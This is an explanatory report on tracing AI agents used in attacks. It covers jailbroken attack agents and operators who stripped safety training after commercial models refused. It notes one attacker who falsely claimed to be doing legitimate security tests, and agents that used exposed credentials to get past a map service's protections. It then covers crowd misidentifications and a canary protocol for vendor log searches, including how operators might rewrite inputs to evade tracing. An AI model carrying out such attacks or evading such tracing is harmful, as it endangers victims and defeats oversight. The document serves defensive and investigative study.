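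ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) reports that the attacker BabidiGhost typed 1,801 orders in nine days. The agent, a version of Hermes Agent set up to ignore its model's safety training, sent 5,779 requests to the model. It targeted more than 50 organisations and datasets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. SOCRadar examined 14 of these targets closely and found that the agent had fully breached two and partly breached three.

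The operator gave about 200 orders a day, so they were directing the agent closely. The orders were in misspelled French (Faisal, 2026, *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks*). This is good evidence that the operator speaks French, but not that they live in France. The server's location doesn't show where they live either, because they had hijacked the server from a small business. The agent's persona file would be weaker evidence of the operator's language than the orders, because the agent came from a toolkit by a French-speaking group called BlackHatSect0r and the operator may have kept some of the toolkit's wording.

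SOCRadar considers BabidiGhost much less skilled than that group. The operator could not find files the agent had produced, and once asked it whether it had any cryptocurrency keys "in memory? Or whatever." An expert would seem to have little reason to fake this in private messages to an agent. SOCRadar therefore had good reason to treat BabidiGhost as a separate operator, though a skilled group could also include a beginner.

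The prompts also show what the operator told the agent to do, which is the evidence missing in MJ Rathbun's case. In one order, which Faisal quotes in SOCRadar's translation, the operator asked for 13 files, each holding 1,000 complete records and the victims' IBANs (bank account numbers), so the agent did not decide on its own to collect them.

SOCRadar found a persona and a Telegram account but did not publish a real name. It says it did not use the credentials it recovered, so it could not look inside the operator's accounts. Police with a warrant could ask Telegram for the phone number behind the account. They could also ask the model provider, which stopped the agent on 14 November by cutting off the operator's key. The provider should have sign-up and payment details for the key, but these would identify the wrong person if the operator had stolen it.

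A week after its first report, SOCRadar published *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026), based on findings from a second server. It describes four weeks in which the agent took over 1,093 servers running Metabase, a data-analysis program. The nine days on the first server were only part of the operation.

### BOSSAI: one operator or three

*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis on 4 November 2026, describes 12 agents that one operator used against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The evidence again came from the operator's own server. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), the server looked like a badly configured development system and held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations and the operator's command history.

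Acronis found that nine of the operator's 12 agents were active and that they could not communicate with each other, so he pasted one agent's report into another by hand. Lagonsin (2026), in *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks*, adds that the agents produced more output than one person could manage, and some of it was wrong. The operator had told the agents not to bother him. One agent found a Honduran military system and dropped it as out of scope, although Acronis thinks the operator might have wanted it. The list of targets is therefore imperfect evidence of what he intended.

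The operator could build a complicated system but depended on models that often refused to help. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure, but when he tried to use them for attacks, they returned refusals and requests for proof that the work was legal. He ran the attacks almost entirely on local models with their safety training removed. No vendor would have logs of those attacks, but the companies behind the commercial models would still have account records that could identify him.

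Acronis was "highly confident" that the operator was a single person in Hualien City, Taiwan. Press accounts of its report did not name the person.

Taiwan's police started with an unlicensed funeral trader, whom they caught on 2 September. He had been telling bereaved families that the authorities had sent him, and police wanted to know how he heard about deaths so quickly. According to 報新聞's *駭入消防救護系統、截聽派遣無線電搶喪葬生意 中壢警溯源再逮4人2人羈押* (2026), investigators compared unusual connections in the emergency services' logs with records of internet use and other digital evidence. This led them to three men with technical backgrounds, and to a fourth who allegedly sold the trader a radio for listening to ambulance crews. Police arrested all four in November, and a court ordered two of the alleged hackers held.

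According to Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026), the authorities say the three alleged hackers ran BOSSAI through rented servers abroad. Police searched areas including Hualien, which supports the location Acronis reported, although Acronis had found only one operator.

Both accounts could be right if one man ran the agents while the others found customers or handled the stolen data. Three people could also have shared a login, because a command history doesn't show who typed the commands. Acronis's claim about the number of people therefore deserves less confidence than its claim about the location. The police could also be wrong about one or more of the suspects. Radar Digital notes that Acronis's findings do not prove that the three took part in every attack, and no court has convicted them.

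The funeral trader also supplied a motive that Acronis's researchers had not found on the server, where they saw no clear aim beyond probably making money. Taiwan's investigators say the group sold records of cardiac arrests to funeral businesses, which used them to reach families first.

### Anthropic and the espionage campaign

A model vendor can read an operator's requests to its model even if the operator hasn't left a server open. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days investigating. The requests it could read included the attackers' false claim to be security staff doing legitimate tests. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions.

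Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Its report explains in some detail how the attackers used Claude but gives almost no evidence for this attribution. It includes no account details, network addresses or comparison with the methods of known Chinese groups. The targets included technology companies and government agencies, which would interest many criminals as well as a foreign government.

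Anthropic's records should be very good evidence of which accounts took part and what instructions their users gave, but not necessarily of who employed those users, because a spy can sign up with false details. Anthropic may have had other evidence, but outsiders can't check it. In 2013, by contrast, Mandiant published more than 3,000 technical indicators with its report on a Chinese army unit, so other security teams could compare them with their own logs.

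Anthropic had some reason to withhold its evidence, since publishing it could show attackers how to avoid detection. But the company could have let an independent group examine the records privately, as OpenAI later did with METR after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic also did not publicly name any of the people behind the accounts.

### Why the operators who get caught are unusual

Much of what the public knows about Kimwolf, BabidiGhost and BOSSAI comes from reused passwords, a home connection and open servers. Other agent cases look similar. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) uses data from an exposed server to reconstruct an operation that ran Claude Code and OpenClaw. CloudSEK found another operator's entire home directory open. Trend Micro was able to read conversations between an attacker and an agent because a server had poor security settings, and *Thailand's Ministry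 of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* draws on three open directories.

These cases cannot show how often operators are careless, because they became public through the operators' carelessness. Suppose 200 of 1,000 operators are careless. If investigators find half of the careless operators and 2% of the careful ones, they will find 100 careless operators and 16 careful ones. Carelessness will then appear in 86% of solved cases, although only 20% of operators are careless.

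The same bias affects what researchers infer about skill. *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (BushidoToken, 2026) reports that newer and smaller extortion groups are visibly trying attack agents, while leading ones such as Akira and Qilin are not. One of the smaller groups ran its agent from the same servers as its public website. BushidoToken argues that the leading gangs have practical and economic reasons to avoid these tools, which may be true, but researchers would also be less likely to notice the tools being used by gangs that hide their servers better.

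Experienced operators also make such mistakes. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) describes seven open servers that SOCRadar linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups. The servers held stolen credentials and chats with AI models.

Cases that vendors discover have a different bias, toward attackers who use the vendors' own services. Anthropic could investigate the espionage campaign because the attackers were its customers, but it would have no logs of an attack that BOSSAI's operator ran on his own models.

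## Wrong identifications by online crowds

Security firms found BabidiGhost and BOSSAI's operator through servers that anyone could open. Members of the public can follow such clues too, sometimes thousands at once. Their best-known mistakes didn't involve AI agents, but a search for an agent's operator could easily go wrong in the same ways.

### The search for the Boston bombers

On 15 April 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people. Reddit users set up a forum to find the bombers and searched photos of the crowd for people with backpacks. The broadcaster GBH (2013) reports that two teenage runners who had nothing to do with the attack appeared on the front page of the New York Post after their pictures had circulated among amateur investigators.

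On the afternoon of 18 April, the FBI released grainy images of two suspects and asked the public to help identify them. That evening, a few Twitter users wrote that one suspect looked like a Brown University student who had been missing for a month. One of these users had gone to high school with the student. A Reddit thread soon focused on him, although some commenters disagreed, according to the blog Angry Asian Man (2013).

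People thought of this student because his family had spent weeks publicising his disappearance. The publicity made him easier to accuse, but it was not evidence of guilt. The classmate's opinion added little because she was looking at the same poor images as everyone else.

The family's Facebook page filled with hateful posts, and they took it down shortly after 10 p.m. Some people, including journalists, saw this as a sign that the family had recognised him in the FBI's images. But the family was about as likely to take down a page that was attracting abuse if he was innocent as if he was guilty, so the removal should not have changed anyone's mind.

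*Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014) measured how a false accusation against a student spread on Twitter after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Until 2 a.m., only one to three posts a minute linked him to the bombing, and most were speculative. Shortly before 3 a.m., two users wrote that Boston police had named him on their radio. False posts then jumped from 40 to 4,690 per ten minutes. The data has gaps, but they are unlikely to explain a hundredfold increase.

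There is no record of the police mentioning the student. They had spelled out another man's surname on the radio, and the false posts named him as the other suspect, though he was also unconnected to the attack. Anyone who had heard that surname might have believed the rest of the post. Most people who repeated the claim had presumably not heard the radio. Reposts often omit the original author, so readers can mistake thousands of copies of one false claim for independent confirmations.

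Starbird and colleagues counted 22,819 false posts about the student and 4,485 corrections, a ratio of about five to one. For two other false rumours about the bombing, the ratios were 44 to one and 18 to one. The FBI named the real bombers just before 7 a.m., and the accusation mostly died out within a few hours.

By then the student's sister had received 58 calls from the media between 3 a.m. and 4:11 a.m. Reporters also contacted her parents, and news trucks came to their home. About a week later, the family learned that he had died before the bombing.

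Reddit's general manager apologised publicly. In *My Innocent Brother Was Made Into a Bombing Suspect*, the sister told Mother Jones that some individuals had apologised to the family, but that the news organisations whose employees had helped spread the accusation had not.

### An invented face in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026, a masked officer of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. X users uploaded frames from a witness's video and asked the chatbot Grok to remove the officer's mask. Grok generated a face, and the picture spread widely. In NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), Hany Farid, a digital image expert at the University of California, Berkeley, warns that AI enhancement tends to invent facial details.

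The generated picture contained no more information about the officer than the original frame, but it was more dangerous because it looked clear enough for people to think they recognised someone. Anyone who relied on it might also have ruled out the right man because his chin didn't match.

People soon posted the picture with a name, and it is unclear where the name came from. People then attacked at least two men with that name. One owned a gun shop in Missouri, and the other was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune.

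*Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, a PolitiFact fact check (Tuquero, 2026), reports that the shop owner resembled the generated face. This might explain why people settled on him, but a likeness to an invented chin and mouth is not evidence that he was the agent. He said he had never been to Minnesota. Meta nevertheless removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal.

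Pictures of other women also circulated at the same time, with false claims that they showed the victim, as Goldin (2026) found in the Associated Press fact check *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online*.

Several news outlets named a different man as the officer. Federal officials had refused to name the officer, but the vice president had said that a car dragged him in June. Those details matched a court filing that named the same man as the outlets. The filing is much better evidence than a likeness because it existed before anyone was looking for the officer.

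### Real people classed as bots

A person can also be mistaken for software. Botometer, a popular research tool, scored Twitter accounts from 0 to 1, with higher scores for accounts that seemed automated. In *The false positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested its third version daily for three months in 2019. Their sample of 4,134 accounts included 1,018 American and German politicians, 955 accounts that were mostly open about being bots, and 2,161 accounts from a collection that Botometer's makers had labelled.

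Many researchers had counted every account above a fixed score as a bot. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested the 0.76 threshold from an earlier German study on simulated populations with 15% bots.

| Accounts in the simulation | Share of flagged accounts that were human | Share of bots missed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sample | 41% | About 80% |
| German politicians and mostly English-language bots | 76% | About 90% |

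In a population of 100,000, the second row means Botometer flagged about 1,500 of the 15,000 bots and 4,750 of the 85,000 humans. It wrongly flagged fewer than 6% of the humans, but those humans outnumbered the bots it caught by three to one. It did much better at telling American politicians from bots, so its accuracy depended heavily on whose accounts it was classifying.

Botometer's makers argued that some of the German politicians might have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who scored above the threshold and found only one who had used any automation, which copied her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had barely used their accounts. The scores were also unstable over the three months, with 27% of the newly collected bots scoring above the threshold on some days and below it on others.

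A better version of Botometer followed in 2020, and researchers kept using it with fixed thresholds. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a 2022 study of tweets about COVID-19, set the threshold at 0.5. In 2023 Twitter ended free access to the data Botometer relied on. Its makers kept it online as an archive of older scores, so it can't assess an account opened for an AI agent this year.

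People now make similar judgements about AI agents without any tool. Under Shambaugh's post about MJ Rathbun's operator, one commenter promoted an agent program they were building, and others accused the commenter of being an agent. A defender replied that the comment was AI-generated but that the project's files pointed to a human author. Both sides could be partly right, since people often post text a model wrote.

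### How a crowd adds up weak clues

The average of many guesses can be more accurate than a single guess, but only if people guess separately. In the Boston search, people could see what everyone else thought, and most were judging the same few pictures.

Suppose the odds that a particular man is the bomber start at 1 to 10,000, and a vague likeness doubles them to 2 to 10,000. He is still almost certainly innocent. But a reader who sees 14 posts about the likeness, and treats each as new evidence, will double the odds 14 times:

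(1 / 10,000) × 2¹⁴ ≈ 1.6

That reader now thinks the man is probably guilty, at odds of 1.6 to 1, although the only evidence is still one vague likeness. Among thousands of candidates, many people will also fit a weak clue by chance.

Crowds also tend to choose a suspect and then look for more evidence against that person. In December 2025, a gunman killed two people at Brown University, and online accounts accused a student whose profile had disappeared from the university's website. Police identified somebody else as the gunman. According to Axios' *Influencers play detective — and unleash chaos* (2025), the student's lawyers said the pages came down as a precaution because influencers were already trying to connect him to the shooting. If so, the early accusations led to the removal that was then treated as evidence against him, as had happened with the Facebook page in 2013.

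Some accounts claimed that the student walked like the gunman. A match like this is worthless unless someone has checked how many other people would match. Earlier that month, the conservative website The Blaze had retracted a story that used the same kind of comparison to accuse a former law enforcement officer of planting pipe bombs.

Axios reports that corrections are rare and seldom reach as many people as the accusation. People who spread a false accusation have little reason to return to it once the real culprit is known, while the person they accused may have to deal with it for years.

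### When an agent copies somebody else

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a crowd naming the wrong person as an AI agent's operator. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people have tried to identify a private operator in public, and Shambaugh withheld the clues he had. Someone falsely accused might also prefer not to draw more attention to the accusation.

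Crowds can easily identify the wrong person because much of an agent's identifying information can come from other people. The agent Rathbun used the name and photo of a zoologist who died in 1943. If the operator had chosen a living scientist, the same reverse image search would have led readers to an innocent person with a plausible scientific background.

| What the agent uses | Whom a search may find | What could clear them |
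|---|---|---|
| A real person's name or photo | That person | Platform records of who controls the account |
| A published persona file | The author of the template | Other agents with the same text |
| Copied code | The original programmer | The platform's record of which account uploaded it |
| An old username | Its previous owner | The date the username changed hands |
| A stolen access key | The customer who lost it | The network addresses that used the key |

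Code is particularly misleading because Git, the program that GitHub uses to track changes, lets people enter any name and email address as the author of their work. An agent that copies a project may also keep its whole history, including the names of programmers who have never heard of the agent.

Usernames can mislead even when nobody is trying to frame their former owner. The cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto reports that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, lost his old X and GitHub usernames while renaming the project. Scammers took them over and used them to promote cryptocurrencies, falsely claiming that he was involved. An investigator who followed an old link to one of those accounts could have blamed Steinberger for the scam.

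An operator could also plant false clues by instructing an agent to mention a rival's town, employer and hobbies now and then over several months. The clues would agree with each other and seem accidental, but they would all come from one instruction. A crowd that multiplied their likelihood ratios as if they were independent would become very confident in the wrong name.

### What public investigation has uncovered

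Despite these dangers, crowds have found things that companies and governments had not disclosed. Independent researchers exposed OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. Volunteers then looked for more sites, and within about a week the researchers had added ten to their report, according to Axios. If outsiders had waited for official disclosure, the owners of the other sites might never have learned what had happened.

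Volunteers also investigated a different group of agents that autumn. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) traced them to the cloud platform of the Chinese company Tencent. Between 28 September and 8 October, the agents tried to answer everyday questions about places in China using Amap, a Chinese map service, and used exposed credentials from other sites to get around Amap's protections.

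Some of these agents called themselves Claude. Eicher and colleagues concluded that the agents were probably mistaken, but a less careful group might have accused Anthropic. Eicher and colleagues also did not treat the use of Tencent's cloud as proof that Tencent ran the agents, since a cloud company has many customers. They described the environment in which the agents' code ran as "consistent with" the systems behind Hunyuan, Tencent's own AI model. Their report lists the questions they sent to Tencent and what they still did not know.

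Crowds can also help without naming anyone. After the Brown shooting, a Reddit user described a suspicious man and a vehicle they had seen on campus, without needing to guess who the man was. Investigators interviewed the user, and Rhode Island's attorney general credited the resulting information with breaking the case open.

### Before naming anyone

The Reddit forum that searched for the Boston bombers had a rule against posting unconfirmed personal information. Its moderators left the post about the student up anyway, and one cited the rule only when apologising afterwards. A rule like this works only if somebody enforces it while people are angry and the name is still unconfirmed.

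A better approach is to give the evidence privately to a platform, a model vendor or the police, whose records could confirm or rule out the suspect. Companies may do nothing, particularly if the agent is their own, so an investigator can set a deadline and, if they miss it, publish what the agent did without naming a private person.

Investigators should try to preserve the records before contacting the suspected operator, who could delete the machine that holds the best evidence. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete Rathbun's account, which kept the public record available but could not protect anything on the operator's machine.

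Investigators should also say how confident they are in each link, as Cable and colleagues did for the urlquery.net scans. Stating confidence is useful only if they also give reasons. In 2025, one venture capitalist called the innocent Brown student "very likely" the gunman, and the phrase probably made the accusation more convincing.

Investigators can test their reasons for suspecting someone by naming a specific alternative explanation. Shambaugh gave odds for three explanations of Rathbun's attack, so readers could see which evidence distinguished them and dispute his figures. An investigator who suspects a programmer because their name appears in an agent's code should ask whether the name would also appear if a stranger had copied the programmer's code. If it would, the name is not evidence against the programmer.

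Finally, the accused person should have a chance to reply before publication. The Missouri shop owner could have explained where he was on the day of the shooting, and a programmer might be able to show that somebody had stolen their access key. But a denial, like the one from Rathbun's operator, proves little. Silence proves even less, as in 2013, when the student people accused had been dead for a month.

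## Marked text: asking model vendors to search their logs

A model vendor may hold records that would confirm or clear a suspect, but it can't search millions of sessions using a description like "the agent that harassed me". Chocron and colleagues propose that an investigator place a canary, a distinctive piece of content the vendor can search for, where the agent will read it. If the agent passes the canary to its model, it appears in the vendor's logs beside a customer account. This narrows the search more than a fingerprint, which points to everyone who uses the same model.

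### From a planted phrase to an account

Suppose an agent keeps sending a woman abusive messages. She reports it to an authority, meaning a police force or other organisation that vendors have registered in advance. The protocol then has four steps:

1. The authority puts a canary, such as an invented reference number, in a reply to the agent and notes the time.
2. It asks every participating vendor to search for the canary around that time.
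3. Each vendor searches the text that its customers' agents sent to its models in that window.
4. A vendor that finds the canary either deals with the operator itself, perhaps with a warning, or gives the authority the account details if the law permits.

If the agent doesn't accept messages, the authority has to guess where it will go next. This is easy if the agent keeps returning to one website, and harder if the authority knows only that it attacks a certain type of organisation. The authority plants canaries in the likely places, with an alarm that records when the agent opens them. Chocron and colleagues have not fully tested this version.

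Security companies already sell similar decoys. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) argues that agents pursue their objectives so persistently that they are at least as easy to bait as human intruders. For example, an agent that wants access to a cloud service will try to use a planted access key. Thinkst's decoys warn a network's owner about an intruder, but they don't involve the intruder's model vendor.

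Any passage the agent has already read can serve as a canary if it is long enough to be unique, so investigators don't always have to plant one. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face could in principle have asked vendors to search for the names of internal files that the intruder had opened.

The agent's own words might also be enough to trace it, since vendors log what their models write. MJ Rathbun's 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh was probably in the logs of one of the several vendors its operator used. The vendor would need to look for sessions that produced the text before it appeared online, because many readers may have pasted it into a chatbot afterwards.

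### Exact strings and recognisable meanings

A lexical canary is an exact sequence of characters, such as a reference number, a filename or a random code, which the vendor finds with a text search. A semantic canary is a pattern of meaning, such as a tone of voice, a topic or a type of web page. The vendor needs a classifier to recognise it, and the classifier can be wrong.

A long random code will almost certainly not occur anywhere else. When agents passed on text unchanged, Chocron and colleagues recovered nearly all lexical canaries with almost no false positives. Most operators whose agents cause harm by accident would have no reason to alter incoming text, so a code should usually be enough to find them.

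Even a perfect match shows only that a session contained the code. If the woman pastes the conversation into ChatGPT to ask for advice, her own account will match. If the code is on a public page, the account of anyone who asks an AI assistant to summarise that page will also match. The vendor should therefore check whether the matching session also produced the abusive messages.

An operator who expects to be traced can have software rewrite everything before the model sees it. Chocron and colleagues recommend countering such operators with canaries that the agent needs for its task. An agent exploring a stolen file system needs the filenames, for instance, so removing them all would cripple the agent.

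They also recommend planting several canaries at once. The authority picks *k* of them at random from a larger list, and the vendor reports a session only if it finds at least *m* of the *k*. Suppose *k* is 5, and a classifier recognises each canary 80% of the time in the right session and 2% of the time in an unrelated one. If its errors are independent, the choice of *m* has these effects:

| Canaries required | Chance of finding the right session | Chance of flagging an unrelated session |
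|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 9.6% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.008% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | Almost zero |

A small follow-up experiment, *Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, found that planting an extra canary can help recover many more chats. It used 200 artificial chats, which a program paraphrased before the search. The search recovered 47.5% of them when it required both of two canaries, and 78.5% when it required any two of three. Neither rule flagged any of 200 unmarked chats, but a test that small could miss a false-positive rate of 1%.

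### Conversations, web pages and hacking exercises

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries in three settings. For conversations, a small open-weight model, Qwen 2.5-7B, wrote both sides of exchanges such as scams and customer-service chats, then worked the canaries into the other person's messages. For web pages, a language model rewrote pages from a public web archive to show signs of several types of site, such as a charity, a casino and a hobby page. For cyber sessions, an agent tried to solve hacking exercises on 15 purpose-built websites that contained similar canaries.

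With five canaries, the results were:

| What the agent read | Marked sessions recovered | False-positive rate | False matches among 100,000 unmarked sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 10,600 |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 3,600 |

The recovery rates are similar, but the rate for the communication tests is more reliable. Those tests used 180,000 marked and 180,000 unmarked conversations, so chance hardly affects the result. The rate for the hacking exercises corresponds to 27 of 28 sessions, and with so few sessions, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 82%.

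Although there are many conversations, one model wrote them all from a limited set of scenarios, and real customers probably vary much more. A classifier might wrongly flag some of their ordinary habits as canaries.

Another doubt is that, in the hacking exercises, the detectors distinguished marked pages from unmarked ones but did not reliably identify which canaries the pages contained. The researchers had 28 detectors, one for each type of site on the list, and planted no more than seven canaries in a session. On average, 24.7 detectors fired on a marked session and 6.3 on an unmarked one. If 25 of the 28 fire, a search for any seven canaries, planted or not, will find at least five of them about 99% of the time. Two authorities tracing different agents in the same hour could therefore easily get each other's suspect.

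Page length might explain part of the difference. A language model had added material to the marked pages, while the unmarked ones were sparse templates. The researchers did not test unmarked pages of the same length, so nobody knows how many detectors would fire on a long page without canaries.

### What rewriting costs each side

Rewriting the text before it reached the model could reduce recovery of conversations with five canaries to 19.2%. The risk comes mostly from operators who know the list of possible canaries; a general paraphrase reduced recovery only slightly. Planting more canaries helped against operators who knew the list. With nine planted, recovery was 92% when the vendor required two of them and 47% when it required four.

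Recovery held up better in the hacking exercises. With seven canaries, of which the vendor had to find five, it fell from 100% to 96.9% under general rewriting and 84.4% under informed rewriting. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they set the detectors' sensitivity after seeing the results, so these figures are probably somewhat too high.

They argue that tracing favours the investigator because an operator who removes canaries also removes information the agent needs. Their best evidence comes from lexical canaries. The agent solved 51% of the hacking exercises with no filter, 27% with a filter that removed tracking codes in general without knowing about canaries, and 9% (4 of 45 attempts) with a filter that targeted canaries.

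The evidence that rewriting hurts the agent's performance is much weaker for semantic canaries. With five canaries, the agent solved 21.4% of the exercises without rewriting, 17.9% under general rewriting and 25.0% under informed rewriting, so the more dangerous rewriter did not visibly hurt performance. These differences amount to one or two sessions out of 28. The five canaries seemed to hurt the agent in this test, since it solved 46% of unmarked exercises, but it solved 50% with three canaries. The samples are too small to show how much rewriting hurts the performance of an operator's agent.

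An operator could instead try to avoid marked pages. In the same exercises, an operator who refused every page that at least five detectors flagged would also have refused 63% of the unmarked pages.

### Two hundred false matches

Chocron and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 0.20%, far below those in the table. Suppose a vendor achieves this rate, and 100,000 sessions were active when the agent read the canaries. The search will produce about

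100,000 × 0.002 = 200

false matches, and at most one true one. An account picked at random from the results would have about a 0.5% chance of being the right one. If the authority sent the same request to ten vendors of this size, it would get about 2,000 false matches and still no more than one true one.

Under the researchers' proposal, the vendor would rank the 200 accounts by the strength of the match and have staff review the best candidates, rather than suspend them all. This is sensible, but staff would still be reading the private sessions of customers who had done nothing wrong.

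A narrower time window would reduce the number of false matches. If the authority knows the time to the minute and only 5,000 sessions were active in that minute, it should expect about 10. But a narrower window can't exclude other sessions that were running at the exact moment the agent read the canaries.

A better search would add a second round, in which the authority plants a new set of canaries the next day and the vendor checks which of the first day's accounts match again. If false matches are independent between rounds, 0.2% of the 200 innocent accounts will match again, or 0.4 accounts on average. A search that finds the right account 96% of the time would find it in both rounds 92% of the time.

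False matches are probably not independent, though. A travel company's agent reads travel pages every day, so it may well match a travel-related canary on both days. If half of the innocent accounts matched again, 100 of them would remain after the second round.

The hacking exercises provide some evidence that when a page sets off one detector by mistake, it is more likely to set off others. On average, 6.3 of the 28 detectors (22.5%) fired on an unmarked session. If they fired independently, at least five of seven would fire about 0.8% of the time, but the measured rate was 3.8%.

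Using a different kind of canary in the second round would make the two rounds less likely to share an error. A travel company's agent might match two sets of semantic canaries by chance, but it would be very unlikely to contain a random code.

### Why a watermark cannot name an account

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. In the most common method, the vendor's software splits the vocabulary into two lists before the model picks each word, and makes words on one list slightly more likely. Suppose half the words in ordinary text would be on the favoured lists. If 130 of the 200 words in a post are on them, the odds of this happening by chance are about 1 in 75,000, so the post almost certainly came from a model with that watermark.

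Every customer of a model gets the same watermark, so it can show which model wrote a post but not which account requested it. Chocron and colleagues explain that a watermark is in the model's output, whereas a canary is in the input and ends up in a log that already has an account attached.

A vendor could in principle give each account its own watermark, but it would then have to compare the post with every account's pattern. With a million accounts and a 1 in 75,000 chance of a false match for each, about 13 innocent customers would match. Longer posts would reduce the errors, but paraphrasing would weaken the watermark. An agent that clicks buttons or runs short commands also produces little text to mark.

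Researchers have other reasons to mark output. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to identify the responsible agent from the finished text alone when several agents work together and nobody has the logs. Canaries don't work there because they depend on the logs.

### How long vendors keep the text

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API requests for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. An authority that contacts OpenAI more than 30 days after a request will probably be too late. OpenAI can also approve business customers for zero data retention, which means it doesn't store their prompts or responses after processing a request.

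Anthropic briefly took a stricter position when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, requiring at least 30 days of data retention even for business customers. It said it needed the data to detect "sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers objected, and the company partly backed down in September. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default for its strongest models, but eligible customers can get zero retention while Anthropic introduces a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud.

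OpenAI is developing a similar system. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that can warn the company of misuse across several sessions. OpenAI's staff see the type of problem but not the customer's text, even when the system flags that text. This protects customers' privacy, but it means an authority might have to ask the suspect to search their own logs.

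Most troublesome operators would presumably not qualify for zero-retention arrangements, which are for approved businesses, but a thief could use the account of a business that does. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic has seen attackers misuse stolen customer credentials. The search would find nothing if the stolen account had zero retention, and otherwise it would lead to the victim of the theft.

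Companies that host open-weight models may keep even less. Chocron and colleagues name Fireworks as a vendor that their protocol could cover, but Fireworks' *Zero data retention* says that the company does not store prompts or responses for open models unless the customer opts in, and its *Secure Training* confirms that this is the default. Fireworks does log metadata such as the length of a request, but this would not reveal a canary. For models bought through Amazon's cloud, retention depends on the customer's settings, although AWS offers some models only to customers who let it retain data and share it with the model's developer.

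A vendor without logs could still look for a canary in text as it passes through. Anthropic runs safety classifiers on all traffic, including traffic from customers with zero retention, and could presumably add a search for a random code. The authority would have to send the code in advance, and the vendor would be scanning every customer's live messages on the authority's behalf, which is harder to justify than searching a few minutes of old logs.

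### Whether vendors would cooperate

No vendor appears to have adopted the protocol or publicly responded to it. It fits poorly with OpenAI's rule that government agencies must identify the account themselves. The protocol also assumes that the vendor won't warn the operator, but in its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), OpenAI promises to notify users before disclosing their data unless the law forbids notice or the circumstances are exceptional. An authority would usually need a court order to keep an investigation secret.

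*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes one fairly close precedent, a US investigation into websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The sites' administrator told an undercover agent about his use of ChatGPT and shared specific prompts and responses. Investigators then used a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify the account, and the company apparently complied by providing a spreadsheet of data. The public doesn't know what the spreadsheet contained or how OpenAI searched for the account, so the case does not show that the company could quickly search for a canary across all its customers.

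Searching the logs for an exact string should take little compute. Chocron and colleagues tested this on up to 13,000 sessions, and a vendor would only have to search the sessions active at the right time. Semantic canaries would require more work, since the vendor would have to run a new classifier on every session from that period.

### Agents without a vendor

The protocol doesn't cover operators who run open-weight models on their own hardware. Chocron and colleagues argue that many attackers will still use vendors, because the most capable models can't be downloaded. They cite Anthropic's espionage case and a lone attacker who reportedly used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies.

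These cases, like other solved ones, can't show what share of attackers run their own models. Thinkst considers it "almost certain" that real attacks will use models without safety restrictions, as BOSSAI's operator did.

A search that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent uses a particular vendor that keeps its logs. If the search would find the agent 96.4% of the time, an empty result reduces that chance to about 3%. If the operator's rewriting cuts the success rate to 19.2%, an empty result reduces it only to about 45%.

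A canary can also be planted only while the agent is active, and Rathbun had stopped within about a week of the attack. For an agent that has stopped, the authority would have to rely on text the agent had already read or written, and contact the vendors before they deleted it.

### Searches for the wrong people

A government could use the same protocol to identify critics. It could put a code on an opposition website and ask vendors which accounts had read it. The results would include people who had asked an assistant to summarise the page, even if they had never run a harmful agent or posted anything.

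This worry has precedents. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE’s Tactics* reports on US Justice Department subpoenas about people who criticised immigration officers online. In an earlier investigation in Kentucky, undercover agents sent a suspect links to YouTube videos, then obtained court orders for the details of everyone who watched them during one week in January 2023. Together, the videos had more than 30,000 views. One argument for canaries is that a code the police send to only one agent would expose far fewer bystanders than a public video.

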